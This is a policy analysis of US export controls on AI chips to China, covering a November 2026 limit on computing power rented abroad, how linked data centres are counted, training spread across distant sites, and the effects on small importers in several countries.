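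The bill is close to becoming law. Negotiators put it into the annual defence bill, whose text came out late on 8 December 2026. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the text was due before the House Rules Committee the next day and would then go to both chambers for a final vote. The defence bill also contains the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which deal with exports of chips and chipmaking machines. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days.

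### Training one model at several sites

Location checks would not stop buyers who leave their chips where they are and train one model together over the internet. The certificate for small orders did not rule this out, whereas BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing power defines "linked data centers".

In ordinary training, the chips exchange their adjustments to the weights after every step, so they need very fast links. In the most common method for training across distant sites, each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps. The sites then average their changes and continue training from the result.

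The start-up Prime Intellect used this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion weights. According to the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar and colleagues, 2024), up to 14 servers on three continents trained it on a trillion tokens. The servers exchanged updates only once every 100 steps and shortened the numbers from 32 bits to 8, which cut the traffic 400-fold. Utilisation was 43.3 per cent without exchange between sites, 41.4 per cent when all the servers were in the United States, and 36.2 per cent when they were spread around the world. Exchanging data between sites therefore lost the worldwide run about 16 per cent of its computing, and the American run about 4 per cent.

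By the rule of six operations per weight and token, INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger run over the internet, open to anyone with suitable hardware, that trained 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's compute and a two-thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A single buyer with 1,700 H100s could do as much in about eight days.

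These runs are small mainly because the participants had few chips, so they are weak evidence about what 12 buyers with full allowances could do. A 16 per cent loss would raise the number of buyers needed to match a 20,000-chip cluster only from 12 to 15. Memory would not be an obstacle either, because training a model of V3's size takes roughly 11 terabytes for the weights and the values stored alongside them, and 1,700 H100s have 136 terabytes. Even 500 H100s have 40 terabytes, so the lower limit would not have prevented this kind of cooperation.

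The data exchange would be a bigger problem. At 8 bits per number, one copy of the changes is 10 gigabytes for INTELLECT-1 and 671 gigabytes for a model of V3's size. Sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes 8 seconds for INTELLECT-1 and about nine minutes for the larger model. The sites could exchange changes less often, but their copies would then drift further apart and learn less from each step. They could also rent faster lines, which a group spending $470 million on chips could easily afford.

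Large companies already train across several data centres. Google said in 2023 that it had done so for its first Gemini Ultra model, over its own fast network. Epoch AI concluded in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) that a 10-gigawatt training run across sites thousands of kilometres apart was feasible. Distance alone therefore does not keep training below frontier scale, but both examples involve one owner, matching hardware and private fibre. A dozen unrelated buyers would have none of these at first, and any of them could pull out partway through the run.

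Runs over the ordinary internet are much further behind. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but was still about a thousand times smaller than that of frontier models. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in about five years. That seems optimistic, because early growth came from a tiny base and each further step needs participants with far more chips. A 90-day run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra would take the full yearly allowances of about 177 buyers if distance caused no loss of efficiency, and about 211 if the loss matched INTELLECT-1's.

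## The November 2026 limit on computing power rented to Chinese companies

A developer that wants more chips than it can buy can rent them over the internet from a data centre abroad, without setting up false buyers or pooling purchases with other companies. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent any quantity this way without a licence. The rule that took effect on 19 November set a limit of 12,000,000 TPP on such rentals. It also changed the requirements for small importers in several countries.

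### The gap between buying and renting

In January 2009, and again in 2014, BIS advised that selling computing power over a network was not an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS reasoned that sending hardware or code abroad was an export, but a customer who only sends in data and gets back results receives neither.

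Since 17 November 2023, BIS has based licence requirements on where a buyer has its headquarters, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). This made the advice awkward, because a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur needed a licence to buy one H100 but could rent 10,000 from a nearby data centre without one.

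On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close the gap, the Remote Access Security Act. It would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill was still pending in early December. Meanwhile the administration was preparing a rule under its existing powers. In August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described the plan as a "cut-down" AI Diffusion Rule that officials might share with industry in September.

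Nvidia acted before BIS did. On 9 November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the company's partners faced a "51% non-Chinese quota". If the quota applied to computing capacity, an operator with 10,000 H100s could still have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the limit BIS announced a week later.

Officials outside the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the rule. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau. BIS still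 has to interpret and enforce the rule.

The government also issued the rule quickly, as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. He was back in the job by 4 December.

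### Who has to know what

BIS attached the new requirement to the chips rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows, at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or with an ultimate parent there. The same rule applies to re-exports and transfers within a country. BIS reviews applications case by case.

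Under US export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. Officials can infer this awareness if a seller disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including whether they are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from the listed countries.

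Suppose a Norwegian data-centre company with only European customers orders 4,000 H100s in March. The exporter asks about customers, gets a truthful answer and ships without a licence. But if the company had already signed a contract to rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese AI developer, and the exporter knew this, the exporter would need a licence, because 1,000 H100s come to 15.8 million TPP. An exporter that read about the contract in the press and chose not to ask would probably need one too.

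Now suppose the Norwegian company signs the Chinese contract in September, after the chips have arrived. Under US export law, changing how a controlled item is used within a foreign country can count as a transfer, so the company itself needs a licence before it provides the service. Morrison Foerster notes that this requirement applies even to a holder that had no part in the original sale. A firm that buys the data centre in 2028 would therefore also need a licence before providing the service.

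The licence requirement may cover more chips than the Chinese customer uses. BIS applied it to chips "destined for use in data centers" that provide the access. Read literally, this includes chips the Norwegian company orders for its European customers if they go into the same building. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

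A server maker outside the United States cannot avoid the requirement by building American chips into its own machines. US export rules normally exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American content, but BIS has ruled out that exemption where someone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

Two kinds of customer may still escape the limit. One is a company that moves its headquarters out of China, since the requirement depends on where the company and its ultimate parent are based. BIS also wants operators to look at ownership and control, but it is less clear what they should do about a Singapore firm with Chinese founders and investors and no Chinese parent. The other is a Chinese company that rents computing power or builds data centres in the United States. Chips that American data centres buy domestically are never exported, and the SemiAnalysis article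 *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would suit this case better because it deals with the access itself.

### Services that were already running

Many data centres were already renting more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies when the rule came out. BIS gave them until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

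That threat is weaker than a fine for breaking the law, and BIS may have chosen it because these operators received their chips legally and have not changed how they use them. An operator that already has enough chips could keep its Chinese customers and accept the consequences, but few would, because they will need replacements and newer chips and because BIS could put them on the Entity List.

Applying for a licence could also expose an operator to legal risk. Morrison Foerster reports that, in the rule, BIS made "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator that applies will have to describe the service it has been providing, and if BIS considers that service to have been illegal from the start, the description will be evidence against the operator. But the 2009 and 2014 advice, as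 Wiley describes it, would be a good defence for a company that only rented out computing power.

### Adding up linked data centres

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers" taken together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links.

If an operator rents Chinese customers 300 H100s at each of three sites, each site provides about 4.7 million TPP. Together they provide 14.2 million, so the operator needs a licence only if the sites are linked.

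This is hard on large cloud companies, which deliberately run their sites as one system. A company with 30 linked sites exceeds 12,000,000 TPP if it rents an average of 26 H100s per site to Chinese customers, even if each customer is small. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to access for "an entity" in one part of the rule and for "companies" in another, so a reader could take the limit as applying to each customer separately. But the word "aggregate" and the advice about separating customers fit better with a single total for all customers.

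A developer can avoid the limit more easily by renting from unrelated operators. Suppose a Chinese company rents 750 H100s from each of ten such operators. It can then connect the chips with its own software, as Prime Intellect did when it trained INTELLECT-1 on three continents. If the loss from distance is again 16 per cent, the 7,500 chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in under three weeks and perform 10^26 operations in about 15 months.

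The ten operators may not know that they are taking part in the same training run. If the definition depends on how the operators have connected their facilities, it would not cover them. If it also covers links that a customer makes, BIS would have trouble showing that any of the operators knew about the shared run. A register of large rentals would help, as a register of purchases would help against false buyers.

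### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

The rental limit is about 45 per cent of the 26,900,000 TPP in the small-order exception.

| Chip | Rental limit of 2026 | Small-order limit of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 758 | 1,699 |
| B200 | 331 | 742 |
| GB300 | 200 | 449 |
| Rubin | At most about 85 | At most about 190 |

The rental limit is equivalent to just under 95 servers of eight H100s each. A data centre can rent out at most two standard 72-chip GB300 racks. A 72-chip Rubin rack comes to at least 10.1 million TPP, so a second would exceed the limit. The number of chips a Chinese company can rent without a licence will therefore shrink with each generation, as it would have under the 2025 exception.

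The figure is almost exactly the combined TPP of 200 GB300s, at about 60,000 each. Officials may have started from that number of chips, as they seem to have started from 1,700 H100s in 2025. But the match could be a coincidence, because a round figure this large is bound to be close to a multiple of some chip's TPP.

The small-order allowance started afresh each year, but the rental limit applies to what a data centre provides and does not grow. It also restricts computing speed rather than the total amount of work. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for one day reaches 13 times the limit, but gets less than 4 per cent of the computing that 758 H100s can do in a year.

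The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to prevent the use of enough computing power to train or run advanced models. The limit is far too high to stop a company from running an advanced model, since 16 H100s can hold DeepSeek-V3. It restricts training more. With 758 H100s at 16 bits and 40 per cent utilisation, a developer can perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and 9.5 × 10^24 in a year.

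A cluster of 758 H100s could train DeepSeek-V3 in about five months and Kimi K2.5 in seven and a half. Kimi K3 would take more than two years, if the estimate of its pretraining compute is about right, and GPT-6 Astra would take about a century. Developers also need chips for experiments before the final run. Having only 758 H100s in one place would therefore be a real restriction for a leading Chinese developer. The ten-operator example is more worrying, because a developer would need to do little more than sign ten contracts.

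### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems from the rental limit because they "do not pose the same national security threat". A recommender typically represents each user and each item as a list of numbers, based on past clicks, and ranks items by how well they match the user. A video app with hundreds of millions of users does this constantly and can easily need more than 758 H100s.

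This limit depends on how the chips are used, a test BIS had avoided in the small-order exception. BIS has good reason to treat renting differently, because a data centre operator, unlike an exporter, keeps the chips and can measure their use.

The operator can learn a lot about how a customer is using the chips without reading the customer's data. Chips that serve recommendations receive small requests from outside all day, with more arriving when people are awake, and process each in a fraction of a second. Pretraining a language model keeps chips at nearly full power for weeks, during which they exchange large amounts of data with one another but send little outside. The operator's electricity meters and network equipment record most of these differences.

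These signs separate serving from training better than they separate recommenders from language models. Chatbots also get small requests that rise and fall with the time of day, but running one is not exempt. Recommenders also need training, often daily on fresh data. Some newer ones use the transformer design and learn from long sequences of user behaviour, so from the outside their training looks much like a language model's.

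One company may also do both kinds of work on the same chips. If a shopping company rents 5,000 H100s for its evening peak and half of them are idle for eight hours each night, it has 20,000 spare chip-hours a night. It would need about 140 nights to do as much computing as DeepSeek-V3's training took, plus some time lost to stopping and restarting. The operator would see only that its customer had become unusually busy at night.

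An operator that wants better evidence can give the customer servers without fast links between them, which suits many recommenders and makes it much harder to train a large language model. The operator can also insist on running only programs that it or an outside auditor has inspected, and check at random times that nothing else is running. Customers will dislike the second option, because a recommendation program is often a company's most valuable secret. China has also restricted exports of recommendation technology since 2020, so a Chinese customer might need its government's permission to show the code to a foreign auditor.

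The slower links seem the most promising, because the operator can install them once and an inspector can check them by looking. However, they would have to be slow enough to hinder frontier training, and they would also slow down customers that train large recommenders. A signed statement of intended use is also worth having, but a dishonest customer would sign it. An operator that relied on the statement while its meters showed weeks of steady full power would struggle to claim later that it did not know how the chips were being used.

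### Where small importers stand now

In the same rule, BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It removed the small-order exception, the worldwide licence requirement that had made the exception necessary, and the control-list entry for model weights, which contained the threshold of 10^26 operations. Morrison Foerster notes that exporters had been unsure since May 2025 which parts of the old rule still applied.

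The table shows what an exporter needs in order to send one server with eight H100s to a local university.

| University in | October 2023 controls | AI Diffusion Rule as written | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No licence | No licence, with a certificate | No licence |
| Poland | No licence | No licence, with a certificate | No licence |
| Malaysia | No licence | No licence, with a certificate | Licence |
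| Saudi Arabia | Licence | No licence, with a certificate | Licence |
| China | Licence | Licence | Licence |

For buyers in Poland, Switzerland and most other countries, the rules are simpler than they would have been under the exception. A hospital in Warsaw can buy from a local dealer, and neither it nor Roche in Basel needs a certificate or faces a yearly limit. Saudi buyers are back under the 2023 rules, without the exception that would have helped them.

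Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are worse off than under any earlier rule. The small-order exception would have let a Malaysian university import up to 1,699 H100s a year. BIS did not replace it with another small-quantity allowance, so an exporter now needs a licence to send the university even one. ACA, the exception for gaming cards and weaker chips, might help researchers who do molecular simulation, but BIS wrote it for other groups of countries, and an exporter would need to confirm that it covers these five.

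The main exclusion depends on who owns the buyer. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without a licence, subject to monthly reports, according to Stan. A laboratory in Singapore owned by Eli Lilly could therefore receive any number of chips without a licence, while one owned by Roche would need a licence for even one chip. The rental limit, however, applies to a data centre in Singapore even if its owner is American.

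This exclusion gives small users an indirect route to chips, because American cloud companies can still import them into the five countries and rent them out. The rental limit applies only to companies from Macau and Country Group D:5, so a Thai hospital or a Brazilian university can rent without limit. At the $2 per chip per hour that DeepSeek assumed, renting eight H100s costs about $140,000 a year. Buying them would cost about $188,000 at the price Anthropic gave, plus the server, electricity and staff.

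Renting is clearly cheaper for a group that needs the chips for a few months. It is much less suitable for a laboratory that keeps its machines busy for five years, and a hospital may not be allowed to send patient records to an outside company.

The rule could also affect small buyers elsewhere, depending on where they house their servers. A hospital that owns a server may pay a commercial data centre to house it. If that data centre also provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies, the rule, read literally, requires an exporter who knows this to have a licence to deliver the hospital's server. BIS probably did not intend this and could fix it by adding a sentence to the final version.

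The argument for controlling exports to the five countries is that some are diverted to China, and there is some evidence for this. Nanos and colleagues compared trade statistics and found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so servers that pass through a third country create a gap. Much of this trade could be in ordinary servers, but those that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

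The prices are better evidence than the gap, although customs statistics do not identify the chips. They support requiring a licence for large orders to Indonesia and Malaysia, but they are not evidence about Brazil, and they are a weak reason to require a licence for a single server. If BIS allowed each buyer in the five countries eight H100s a year, a smuggler who wanted 20,000 in a year would need 2,500 false buyers. Most of the university groups described earlier would need no licence, or could at least start without one.

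The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system. A university in a neighbouring country cannot be sure that it will still be exempt if it buys a cluster in 2028.

BIS has also reduced the ways in which chip designers in the countries that need licences can show that an advanced processor is not a data-centre AI chip. Chip factories have to presume that it is one unless there is evidence otherwise. A start-up in Singapore that designs a processor for medical scanners could therefore find it harder to have the chip made, even if it does not intend to import an H100.

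### Early effects and the comment period

BIS let shipments already on their way on 19 November continue without a new licence until 21 December if they met certain conditions. Suppliers seem to have stopped shipping other orders before finding out whether they had to. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by Chosun Biz, a South Korean news site, that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot ship servers already on order.

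Nanos and colleagues also relay reports that operators who had signed up Chinese customers are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused lending to such projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. These are early figures from a firm that sells market data, and some of the delayed business may resume once BIS starts to grant licences. If the halt on shipments is as broad as reported, though, it also holds up small orders, such as a single server for a university in Bangkok.

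SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train models inside China and run them abroad. The limit applies to both uses, but requests to a finished model are independent of one another, so a company can spread them over many data centres, with a few hundred chips at each, and lose very little. Training is harder to divide, so the limit is likely to push it back to China, where developers have to rely on Chinese chips, Nvidia chips that BIS has licensed, and smuggled chips.

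BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and can revise the rule afterwards. Morrison Foerster encourages companies to comment on the 12,000,000 TPP threshold and how linked data centres are added together. Existing services must get their licences by 17 February, four weeks after comments close, so operators will probably have to apply before they know whether BIS will change either provision.
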